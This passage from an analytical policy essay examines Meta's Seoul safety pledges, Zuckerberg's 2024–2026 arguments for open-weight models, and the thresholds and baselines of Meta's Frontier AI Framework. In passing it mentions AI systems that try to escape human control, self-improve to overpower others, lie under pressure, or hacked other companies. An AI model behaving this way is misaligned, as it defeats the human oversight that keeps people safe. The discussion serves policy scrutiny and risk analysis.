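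Several of the companies without a framework also publish model weights, including Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Meta therefore did better than some of the signatories with the most similar approach to releasing models. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, co-wrote the 2026 framework for open-weight risks with Concordia AI, more than a year after the deadline.

METR also compared the 12 policies on nine elements, such as capability thresholds, weight security and conditions for halting a release. Six policies, including Meta's, contained all nine. Meta's was among the eight that gave conditions for halting a model's development and the nine that gave conditions for halting its deployment. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague condition counted as much as a strict one. Meta's framework covered fewer dangers than some of its rivals'. It dealt with cyberattacks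 and with chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI's also covered AI that improves itself and Google DeepMind's covered AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, so it was the obvious occasion to examine them. But France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* argued that the final statement emphasized economic opportunity more than the measures agreed at Bletchley and Seoul. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the gathering coordination against AI safety. The companies that missed the deadline faced no visible consequence.

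A year later, companies made new promises at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Meta among the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Indian developers. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures.

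Neither the promise on usage data nor the one on language testing concerns the severe risks covered in Seoul. The first is also harder for an open-weight developer to keep, because Meta can measure how people use its own apps but not how they use downloaded copies of Llama. Meta can do the language testing before release, as any developer can.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, objected that people had discussed loss of control and threats to national security in the corridors, but that neither was in the official outcome. One contribution to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.), a Carnegie India collection on the summit, traces a shift from existential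 risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. The next summit will be in Switzerland.

### Are such pledges worth having?

The best argument for the Seoul commitments is that they got companies to put their safety policies in writing. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal had to ask Zuckerberg whether Meta had any policy for withholding a model, whereas from February 2025 they could have read one. Outsiders can compare a published framework with those of other companies, look for gaps, and check later releases against it. Legislators can also build on it. METR quotes a California law, Senate Bill 53, that requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Voluntary pledges also let companies try different methods while nobody is sure which ones work.

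The argument against the commitments is that a company gets credit for signing whether or not it changes anything. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action. The Seoul text allows this because each company chooses its own threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A company that misses the deadline, as several did, stays on the list of signatories.

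The requirement to publish a framework probably had some effect on Meta. It was specific and had a deadline, and Meta, which had no framework when it signed, published one just in time. Competition may also have contributed, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs by August 2024 and Meta would have looked careless without one.

Meta met the deadline for publishing a framework, but this is weak evidence that it would have kept the promise in paragraph IV. Writing a framework requires little beyond staff time and exposure to some criticism, so even a weak pledge can be enough to get a company to do it. Withholding a flagship model in 2024 or 2025 would have hurt Meta's business far more, because it used free downloads to attract developers and compete with OpenAI and Google.

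## Zuckerberg's public case for open models, 2024 to 2026

On 23 July 2024, Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside the release of Llama 3.1, arguing that publishing powerful models makes the world safer. Two months earlier, Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, accepting that a model might be too dangerous to deploy. Zuckerberg wrote about open models again in 2025 and 2026, and his position shifted each time.

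### What openness offered developers and Meta

Zuckerberg began his case for open models with Unix, an operating system that several large technology companies once sold in competing closed versions. Linux, which anyone could modify, started as the cheaper option and became the standard for cloud computing. Zuckerberg expected AI to "develop in a similar way", as Columbia Journalism Review noted. He also predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they were not. Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

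In the essay, Zuckerberg listed several practical benefits for developers. They could train an open model further on their own data without sending that data to another company, and no supplier could change the model or its terms while they were relying on it. Zuckerberg said the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much to run as GPT-4o. These are good reasons to publish models, but few of them require publishing the strongest one. A hospital that wants to keep its records in-house needs an open model that is good enough for its work, and it would lose little if Meta withheld a single dangerous model.

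For Meta, the main benefit was independence. Zuckerberg resented Apple's control over what Meta could offer on iPhones and did not want a few AI companies to gain similar control. Building its own model would protect Meta from that, but he argued for publishing it too, because a model only Meta used would not attract outside tools, cheaper ways of running it or chips designed to suit it.

Zuckerberg gave figures for the savings from openness in April 2024 in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said Meta had published its server and data centre designs, suppliers had standardised on them, and the lower prices had saved it billions of dollars. He added that Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so if outsiders found a way to run its models 10 per cent more efficiently, it could save $10 billion.

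Zuckerberg also told Patel that the licence clause on companies with more than 700 million users was meant to get Meta a share of the revenue if a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon resold Llama, not to stop those companies from using it. Columbia Journalism Review reported industry analysts' view that Meta, which had no cloud business of its own, gained from an open approach because it could form partnerships with companies that did. According to Time, Meta's strategy also put its competitors under financial pressure.

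Two of Zuckerberg's reasons depended on market conditions in 2024. He wrote that competitors had similar models, so publishing one gave away little, and that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. Three months earlier he had told Patel that he might change his mind if the model became "more of the product itself". Opening it would then be a "trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think Meta was in that position yet. Asked about a model that cost $10 billion to develop, he said he would publish it if it was safe and "as long as it's helping us".

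### The safety argument

Zuckerberg divided the harm AI might do into two kinds. Unintentional harm happens when nobody running the system wants it, as when a model gives bad health advice or, in more speculative cases, copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense. Intentional harm happens when someone uses a model to hurt others. He thought most of people's worries were about unintentional harm, and that open models were safer in this respect because anyone could examine them.

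The comparison with open-source software only partly supports this. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can correct the faulty lines and send the correction to everyone. Researchers with a model's weights may well find more faults, but the weights contain no such lines to correct. Repairing a fault usually means further training, and the repair reaches only people who replace their copies. That may be good enough for bad health advice. If researchers discovered that a published model was trying to escape human control, openness would have helped them notice but would also have spread the model.

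Zuckerberg wrote that models learn from the internet, so the risk of intentional harm depends on whether a model helps someone do more harm than a search engine would. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms. He argued that wide access would then be the better protection, because governments and large institutions would have more computing power than a lone criminal and could keep such people in check as long as everyone had models of a similar generation.

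Zuckerberg based this argument partly on Meta's experience running social networks, where its AI systems catch fake accounts and other abuse by less sophisticated opponents. But Meta can see and delete Facebook posts, whereas nobody else can see what a criminal asks a private copy of Llama. The defender's extra computing power therefore helps only once the attack reaches something the defender can observe.

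Attackers and defenders also have different tasks, since an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Suppose a hospital's computer systems contain 100 security flaws. The hospital uses its greater computing power to find and repair 95 per cent of them, and a criminal gang has a 20 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. If the two searches are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.2) that a particular flaw is both unrepaired and known to the gang. The gang then has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of having at least one way in. If the hospital repairs 99.9 per cent of the flaws, that chance falls to about 2 per cent.

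Zuckerberg's condition that both sides have similar models helps the hospital. If the gang uses the same model, it will probably miss many of the flaws that the hospital missed, so the 63 per cent is probably too high. If the gang has a better model, it may find exactly those flaws. His argument could therefore work in cybersecurity if defenders have good models, look for nearly every flaw and install the repairs. Hospitals and small firms often fail to install repairs, and giving a government more computing power would not fix that.

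Biological weapons are a harder case, because people cannot be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Patel asked how open AI would stop someone from making one, and suggested that the answer might be to develop vaccines very quickly. Zuckerberg returned to computer security, arguing that a weaker AI would have less success against systems protected by a stronger one. When Patel asked whether biology worked in the same way, he answered, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He said that worry about bioweapons made sense and that developers could leave some knowledge out of a model's training. This precaution is taken before release and does not rely on a balance of power afterwards.

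Hostile states have plenty of computing power, so Zuckerberg needed a different argument about them. He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights and most technology companies could not prevent it. He argued that closed models would then leave a few large companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, while universities and start-ups went without. The argument is awkward for a company that had twice promised governments that it would secure its unreleased weights. He also treated theft and publication as roughly equivalent, although publication gives a model to everyone, not just the government that would have stolen it.

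Concentration of power is also a danger, and keeping models closed does nothing to reduce it. Patel, while pressing Zuckerberg on bioweapons, said he would be disappointed by a future in which AI was not widely available. Time reported that many people in AI safety still rejected the case for open models. They warned that open models had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes, and that more powerful ones could lead to much worse, which Time called "a Pandora's box".

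### Reservations in April 2024

Zuckerberg told Patel that he was strongly inclined towards open source but had not committed to releasing every model. He said Meta would not release a model if there were "some qualitative change" in what it could do and the company felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

Patel asked what sort of change he meant. Zuckerberg said that this was hard to answer in the abstract and that the question was which behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. He compared this with social media, where Meta had gradually identified 18 or 19 categories of harm and built systems to detect them. But that process relied on Meta being able to respond after a harm appeared. Patel pointed out that users who had a model's weights could remove its safety training. Zuckerberg replied, "That's true," and agreed that it was an issue, but argued that concentrated AI could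 be as dangerous as widespread AI.

Patel also wished that Meta had a written framework, as other developers did, listing the specific findings that would stop an open release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was focusing on existing harms, such as fraud and incitement to violence. He expected those to remain the main problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after that. A month later, Meta promised in Seoul to write such a framework. The interview strengthens the case that Seoul influenced Meta, since Zuckerberg had shown little sign of planning one.

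In his April 2025 interview with Patel, Zuckerberg described a commercial risk in ending Meta's open releases. Patel asked whether Meta needed to keep publishing models if others were doing so. Zuckerberg doubted that the others would continue without Meta, because they might only be responding to competition. He gave the example of Android, Google's phone operating system, which started open and became steadily more closed.

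He defended Llama's licence in the same interview. Patel complained that products had to display the words "built with Llama" and that models trained with Llama had to carry its name. Zuckerberg said that only "open-source purists" seemed to object to the terms, though he would reconsider them if they drove developers elsewhere. Meta dropped those terms for Muse Glimmer in 2026.

### "Careful about what we choose to open source"

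On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published an essay, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, to serve their own goals. He still thought that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible. But he added that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

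Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the 2024 essay, in which Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". It also noted that he had left himself some "wiggle room" on Patel's podcast.

Zuckerberg's caution could have been the change of mind he had reserved the right to make. He opened the new essay by claiming that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and a model that could improve itself would plausibly be a "qualitative change". However, he did not name a dangerous ability, describe a test result or refer to the framework that Meta had published five months earlier, so readers could not tell which models he would now hold back.

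Zuckerberg also did not mention that Meta's commercial situation had changed. After the dispute over Llama 4 and the deal with Scale AI, Meta was rebuilding its AI organisation around expensive new staff whose work would be costly to give away.

### "The Future is for Everyone"

Zuckerberg next set out his views at length in summer 2026. On 28 July, the Wall Street Journal published a newspaper version, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026). In it he asked whether superintelligence would belong to a few institutions or empower everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Meta published the full essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. PPC Land counted 6,542 words in it, including 23 uses of "balance of power" and 16 of "open source".

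In 2024, Zuckerberg presented balance of power as a reason to publish weights. In 2026 he treated it as the foundation of safety in general, with open weights as one of several ways to achieve it. He reasoned that no single AI system could be benevolent to everyone, because people have conflicting values. He concluded that perfecting one system could not make the world safe, and that many people and institutions with their own AI systems should check one another, as they do in a democracy or a market.

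Zuckerberg gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, he argued, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do now. He applied the same reasoning to hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their systems.

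The lawyer example works because a court has a judge and rules that limit what either side can do. Zuckerberg's example of an AI hacker has no judge, and it assumes that owners will use their AI to repair their systems before criminals use theirs to break in. He partly acknowledged this problem by proposing a head start for defenders. AI companies would give the US government versions of new models still in training, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems before the public got access.

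This proposal changes the 2024 argument, in which Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have models of similar generations. He now wanted defenders to have more computing power and, in some cases, more advanced models. That is a better safety argument because it does not depend on defenders winning when both sides are equally equipped, but it makes safety depend partly on unequal access. Zuckerberg wanted individuals to be powerful enough to check governments, and police and armies to stay powerful enough to check individuals. He recognised this conflict as a constant tension in democracy and did not say how much power each side should have.

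Zuckerberg asked for humility about biological risks, because there were few precedents. He wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely had, perhaps because it was less profitable than cybercrime. He wanted governments to control the physical materials and speed up approval of new treatments, while AI companies kept working to reduce the risk in their models. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy".

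That plan is risky but possible for a closed model, and it comes too late for an open-weight one. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks. If attacks have been rare because few people with the motive had the skill, a model that supplies the skill would remove that limit.

Self-improving AI presents a bigger problem for the argument, and Zuckerberg raised it himself. He imagined a system that learned to get 100 times more intelligence out of the same electricity, and could then overpower everyone else combined even with a small fraction of the world's computing power. If such a system had 5 per cent of that computing power and only it became 100 times as efficient, its effective power would be 5 (0.05 × 100) against 0.95 for everyone else, or about 84 per cent of the total.

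Zuckerberg answered that several companies might reach this point together, and that Meta and others should build enough data centres for people to direct "the significant majority" of intelligence. But in the example, people already direct 95 per cent of the hardware and still lose. The balance holds only if the improvement spreads quickly to everyone else's computers. He wrote elsewhere in the essay that competitors copy innovations within months, which might be quick enough if self-improvement is gradual, but not if a system can make the whole gain in a few weeks.

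### Critics and replies

Chan and Ortutay reported objections from two non-profits. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought that it or anyone could control something far more capable, and called for governments to pause advanced AI development. His objection also applies to closed models. Zuckerberg's plan relies on people using their AI systems to check one another, so it fails if people cannot control those systems.

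Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that shared access to open models was important for protecting things like voting systems against AI hacking. But he thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, however open, and he wanted as much competition as possible.

Other critics asked who owned the computers. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, pointed out that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power, which is hard to reconcile with talk of decentralisation. A Tencent Technology article, Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), similarly argued that personal superintelligence needs huge infrastructure, which favours large operators, so the plan might lead to even more centralised platforms. Publishing weights helps only to the extent that people can afford to run them. Zuckerberg's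 reply, in effect, was that Meta would build more capacity and offer free or cheap access, which would let people use superintelligence but leave Meta owning the computers.

Zuckerberg argued that market pressure would address worries about control. In August he wrote that people will not trust an agent (an AI that acts on their behalf) if it works against them, so if billions of people were using and scrutinising agents, developers would have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests. In September he declined to join the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in calling for AI development to be paced, saying that it was up to each company to make its technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying that people "won't want to use agents that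 are misaligned with them". He named legal liability as the other safeguard.

Customers punish products that fail them, but they have less reason to punish a product that serves them well and hurts somebody else. A criminal would prefer such an agent. Liability could help deter such harm if victims could trace it to a company that could pay, but with open weights they may find only an anonymous user with an altered copy. People may also trust an agent for years before it faces a situation where it behaves badly, so wide adoption is weak evidence that it is safe.

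Zuckerberg's view had influence beyond Meta. According to Yank-Jacobs, Zuckerberg wrote the AI safety statement that company heads signed at the White House in September 2026. President Trump called the statement "morally binding", and Yank-Jacobs called it toothless.

### Can Meta believe this and still withhold weights?

The essays do not contradict the pledges outright. In April 2024 Zuckerberg reserved the right to hold a model back. In July 2024 he wrote that Meta tested its models to reduce risks before release, and in 2025 he asked for care. In August 2026 he promised only to resume releasing "some" open models, and gave Meta's independent directors a role in approving the safety criteria for releases.

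The Seoul commitments have Meta judge how dangerous a model would be if released, while Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument also counts the danger of holding it back. If Meta scored a model's risk at 50 against a threshold of 30, the commitments would require it to withhold the model. But if Meta believed that leaving such a model in a few hands carried a risk of 60, the balance-of-power argument would favor release. A company that sincerely held this view could sign the pledge and later want to break it for safety reasons. More likely, it would set its threshold high enough to avoid the conflict, which the commitments allow.

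Zuckerberg's essay conflicts with the Seoul commitments more over withholding a model entirely than over keeping its weights private. He described the most dangerous scenario as leading companies "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". A closed model that the public can use through an app does not fit that description, so Meta could keep its weights private without contradicting the essay. But the Seoul commitments can also require a company not to deploy a model at all. A company that built such a model and used it only internally would be doing what Zuckerberg called most dangerous.

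Zuckerberg's argument also conflicts with the Seoul commitments on timing. He warned that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead, although he allowed that a longer lead might leave time to reduce new risks. By that reasoning, the time Meta should spend on safeguards depends on how close its competitors are, and Meta might release a dangerous model sooner because a Chinese one was about to appear, but the Seoul commitments contain no exception for competition.

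### Principle or commercial interest

Yank-Jacobs wrote that the August essay was either a cynical cover for Meta's business interests or a sincere but confused statement of values. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* took the first view, describing the future in the essay as mainly good for Meta.

The dates support the commercial reading. Zuckerberg was most enthusiastic about openness when Meta had no models to sell and needed developers to adopt Llama, and he became cautious when Meta was spending heavily to catch up. In 2024 he had said openness would be harder to justify if the model itself became the product, and by mid-2026 Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1. The August essay included plans to auction extra computing power to paying users. It did not mention advertising, as PPC Land observed, although that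 is how Meta makes its money and a personal agent would know a great deal about its user.

There is also evidence that Zuckerberg is sincere. He raised the danger of concentrated AI with Patel in April 2024, when he could have talked only about Meta's savings, and it has remained his main argument since. He also stated his reservations before Meta had an obvious commercial reason to stop publishing. He could hold the belief for years and act on it only when Meta can afford to. The belief would still have some effect, because Meta would publish models in situations where another company with the same finances would not.

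Meta published a version of Muse Spark while selling access to the same family, which gave customers a way to stop paying. This is modest evidence of such an effect. But Meta waited until October 2026 and kept the stronger Muse Wonder to sell. A company that cared only about revenue could have done the same to win back developers with the older model while charging for the better one.

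## The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Patel told Zuckerberg in April 2024 that he wished Meta had a written list of the findings that would stop it from publishing a model. Meta published a document of roughly that kind, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. In the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta also argued for releasing models openly, writing that "Open sourcing AI is not optional" and calling it essential to American leadership in technology.

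Meta (2025) applied the framework to its "forthcoming most advanced models", which left out the Llama models already in circulation. The introduction defines the covered models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, while the appendix includes only those that exceed them. A model that only matched OpenAI's best would therefore be covered under the first definition but not the second. The difference mattered because Meta was more often catching up than leading. When Meta rewrote the framework in April 2026, it described the narrower definition as the old one.

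Meta issued version 1.0 of the framework and then version 1.1. The change log at the end of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a single entry for February 2025, "Initial version", and none for version 1.1. In version 1.1 Meta still called the document its first iteration. METR marks several other companies' policies as updated, but not Meta's. The changes between the two versions were probably small. The wording discussed here is from version 1.1.

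### Six outcomes and four criteria

Meta worked backwards from six catastrophic outcomes to decide what to test. For each outcome, it described one or more threat scenarios, meaning ways someone could use a model to bring the outcome about. It then gave examples of the enabling capabilities a model would need for each scenario to work.

Three outcomes concern cybersecurity. In one, an AI breaks into a company's network from start to finish without human help, even though the company has installed every update and uses multi-factor authentication. In another, an AI finds and exploits "zero-day" flaws, which defenders do not yet know about, in popular programs before anyone can repair them. These flaws would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. In Meta's third scenario, an AI runs large-scale "pig butchering" scams from start to finish for much less than criminals would pay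 on the black market. In these scams, a fraudster befriends a victim over a long period before taking their money.

The other three concern chemical and biological weapons. Meta wanted to prevent people of low or moderate skill from obtaining known weapons of medium impact, skilled groups from obtaining high-impact biological weapons, and skilled groups from developing new ones. In one scenario for the least skilled group, a small cell learns enough science to carry out complex laboratory work. The AI capabilities that would enable this include PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert. Meta did not publish the full steps of any scenario, because it was still working out how to balance transparency and security.

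Some of these descriptions set a high bar. The network in the first cyber scenario has state-of-the-art protection, so a model that could break into an ordinary hospital running out-of-date software would not meet the description, however much damage it did. Meta lowered that bar in April 2026.

A risk had to meet four criteria to get into the framework:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a chain of causes leading to the outcome and can simulate at least one scenario along it.
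- Catastrophic: the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that level of skill or at that cost, using existing tools and resources.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly repair it.

Meta presented the criteria as a way to keep the framework practical, and they do stop it from listing every imaginable harm. But they also exclude dangers that build up slowly and dangers that nobody yet knows how to simulate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparison of 12 companies' frameworks by the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave Meta and OpenAI credit for publishing criteria at all. They said neither company explained why the risks it left out failed to meet them.

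The framework's most conspicuous omission was AI that causes harm without a malicious user. Three days after the framework came out, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that it was strange to cover only misuse when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend that year. The framework does mention automated AI research, but METR observed that Meta treated it as something that could make a model better at other dangerous tasks, not as a danger in its own right. Meta added loss of control in April 2026.

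Meta wrote that it might remove an outcome that no longer met the criteria, including the "net new" criterion. If a competitor released a model that let small cells make a weapon, people could then make the weapon with existing tools, and the outcome would no longer be net new. Read literally, the framework would then allow Meta to stop testing for that danger. Meta probably did not intend this, but its definitions of the risk levels include the same comparison with whatever already exists.

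### How Meta tests a model and who decides

Before training a model, Meta chooses comparable models, its own and other companies', as a "reference class" to estimate what to expect. If Meta thinks the new model may go well beyond the current frontier, it first holds a threat-modelling exercise in which experts look for new ways to misuse the model.

Meta first tests an early saved copy of the model to check whether it performs well enough on all the enabling capabilities for a scenario. If it does not, training continues, and Meta typically repeats the tests near the end of training. If it does, Meta studies whether the model could make the scenario succeed. Meta may also run an uplift study, which measures how much the model helps by comparing people who attempt a task with it to a control group who attempt the task without it.

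The tests are supposed to account for how Meta plans to release the model and the tools an attacker might connect to it. Meta did not say whether testers would also try removing the model's safety training, the obvious step for an attacker with a downloaded copy.

Each threat scenario covers what Meta calls an essential part of the path to the catastrophe. Meta concluded that a model that could not uniquely enable the scenario could not be used to cause the catastrophe, since the essential part would still be a barrier. That reasoning is sound only if every path to the catastrophe includes that part. Testers who rule out the scenarios on Meta's list have ruled out only those paths, and whether others remain depends on how complete the list is.

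If a model does enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and checks whether any other barrier remains. For example, a model might be able to guide a small group through the laboratory work for a weapon, but the group might still have no way to spread it. Meta would add the missing step to the framework as a new scenario and reassess the model, which could then move down from critical to high. This is reasonable if the new barrier is real, but it lets Meta revise its rules while it is deciding about a particular model, when it has the most reason to find a barrier.

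The final decision belongs to "a leadership team". Research and product staff, with help from other specialists as needed, review the risk that remains after safeguards. The leaders then request more tests or safeguards, or approve the release. Meta did not name the people or offices involved, and it gave nobody outside the company a veto. It did not promise to publish a model's risk rating, although it planned to keep publishing research papers and model cards, which are short documents describing how a developer built and tested a model. If Meta released a model, outsiders could infer that its leaders had rated its risk moderate, but they might not learn why.

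### What each level triggers

Meta sorts models into three levels, and each has consequences for release, further development and security.

| | Moderate | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The model would not provide significant uplift towards a threat scenario | The model provides significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context |
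| Release | Allowed, with safeguards that depend on the tests and the type of release | None until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | None |
| Development | Continues | Continues | Stops until Meta finds adequate safeguards |
| Security | Depends on the type of release | Only a core research team has access, with protection against hacking and theft | Only a small number of experts have access, with protection as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable" |

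Meta promised not to release a high-risk model externally until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. Publishing weights is one form of release, and Meta made no separate promise about it. Meta also promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical level. It may publish the weights of a moderate-risk model but does not have to, though it wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models".

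The framework's definition of "release" also covers using a model inside Meta's own products. Since Meta ruled out only *external* release for high-risk models, it could argue that it was free to run one inside WhatsApp. But the security rule limits access to such a model to a core research team, which would prevent it from serving WhatsApp users, and Meta did not reconcile the two rules.

Lowering a model's rating from high to moderate is difficult for an open-weight developer. Meta's four examples of mitigations were further training, filters and procedures for responding to misuse, checks that block sanctioned users or particular locations, and staged release. Anyone who holds the weights can switch off the filters and location checks and undo the further training. Staged release gives other people time to prepare but leaves the model as dangerous as before. If Meta applied its rules strictly,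 it would rarely be able to publish the weights of a model that had started at high. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might do more, but Meta would have to do that before it knew the rating, or else train the model again.

Meta also wrote that for any model below the critical level, it would weigh benefits as well as risks in deciding how to develop and release it. This includes models at the high level, which the framework marks "Do not release". Meta did not say how the two rules fit together. Most likely, benefits count only once the risk is down to moderate, since otherwise Meta could release a high-risk model whenever it judged the benefits sufficient. Meta admitted that benefits are hard to quantify and that judging them involves some subjectivity.

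### The wording that decides the rating

The critical level depends on the phrase "uniquely enable". The Center for AI Policy asked whether Meta's model would still count if another company's model could also enable the attack, or if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon. Meta's appendix gives an answer that isn't reassuring, which is that a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

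Read literally, the framework's definition makes a model critical only if the scenario would not occur without it. If Meta and a competitor each planned to release a finished model that could guide a novice through making a weapon, neither model would be critical, because the novice could use one if the other were unavailable. Yet the attack could not happen unless at least one of them was available. Stelling and colleagues noted more generally that Meta had defined the risk relative to existing capabilities instead of by the absolute harm.

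Meta defined a high-risk model as one that gives significant uplift but does *not* enable any threat scenario, and a critical-risk model as one that uniquely enables a scenario. A model that enables a scenario, but not uniquely, fits neither definition. Meta would presumably rate it high if the uplift was significant. But if other models already give the same help, the uplift is small, and Meta can rate the model moderate and release it.

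The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have *all* the enabling capabilities to meet a threshold, so one that helped with a single important step would not meet it. This is right about how a model reaches the critical rating but overstates the requirement for a high rating. Meta can rate a model high if it significantly improves performance on key tasks, even if it cannot do everything the scenario requires.

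Meta defined its scenarios in advance but gave no number for how much uplift towards one would be "significant". It explained that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to provide definitive metrics, so experts would discuss the evidence and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published four days after Meta's framework, describes thresholds as "predefined notions of risk" that signal when a company has to do more.

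A numerical threshold does not guarantee a strict rule. METR quotes two thresholds from the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the tests could check both rules, but a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass the second. Meta's vaguer rule could be stricter or laxer than xAI's, and nobody outside Meta can tell which. Meta had a fair scientific reason for not choosing a number, but the decision also left its leaders free to rate each model as they saw fit.

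The phrase "in the proposed deployment context" affects open releases most. A model reaches critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the setting it has proposed. If a planned open release has no adequate mitigation, as may happen, the model would be critical and development would stop. If Meta then proposed to offer the model through an application with strong filters, it could argue that the risk was mitigated and the model was no longer critical. This is sensible for decisions about releasing weights, since it moves Meta toward keeping a dangerous model closed. But it also makes the promise to stop development easy to avoid, because Meta can nearly always propose a narrower deployment.

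At the high level, Meta promised protection against hacking and theft without conditions. At the critical level, where theft would do the most harm, it promised protection only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The first condition is reasonable, since no company can promise the impossible, but the second lets Meta reject an effective protection because it costs too much or slows research. Fewer people would have access at the critical level, which reduces the risk from insiders, but Meta did not list the protections it would use against outside attackers.

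### How the baseline changes the answer

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that people succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 10 per cent of the time without AI, 30 per cent with models already available to the public, and 35 per cent with Meta's new model. Suppose also that Meta's leaders have privately decided that an increase of 20 percentage points is significant.

The same model with the same test results can be rated high-risk or moderate, depending on the baseline. The new model adds 25 points compared with no AI, so it is high-risk and Meta may not release it. If the baseline is the public models, it adds five points and is moderate, so Meta may publish the weights.

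Meta's framework partly fixes the baseline. Its appendix defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". On that definition the baseline is 30 per cent and Meta may release the model. But the definition applies only to a kind of study that Meta "may" carry out. The table of risk levels refers to significant uplift without stating a baseline, so leaders who relied on other evidence could choose a different one.

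Meta also did not specify which existing models count. Suppose the 30 per cent comes from a competitor's closed model tested with its filters off, and people using only open-weight models succeed 15 per cent of the time. For a criminal whom the competitor's filters would stop, 15 per cent is a realistic starting point, so Meta's open model would add 20 points and reach the invented threshold. An open-weight developer ought to consider this, because its release would let such people get around the competitor's refusals as well as adding a little skill. Meta's earlier releases presumably count as existing models too, so each one makes the next look safer, which is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

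Other Forum members chose different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and METR's excerpts show Google DeepMind using a baseline without generative AI. With either baseline, the new model would be about 25 points above the starting point, depending on what the tools of 2021 could do. However, Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both added clauses that let them judge their safeguards against competitors' practice. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had released something equally dangerous without equivalent safeguards, its own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic and OpenAI would still notice the danger but might relax their safeguards because of a competitor, whereas Meta might never rate the model as dangerous.

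There is a serious argument for Meta's baseline. Suppose 40 groups attempt the task each year, and 12 would succeed with the public models and 14 with Meta's. Withholding Meta's model would prevent two successes but lose all the model's benefits to hospitals, researchers and small companies. People usually judge decisions by what they change, and Meta cannot take back what others have published.

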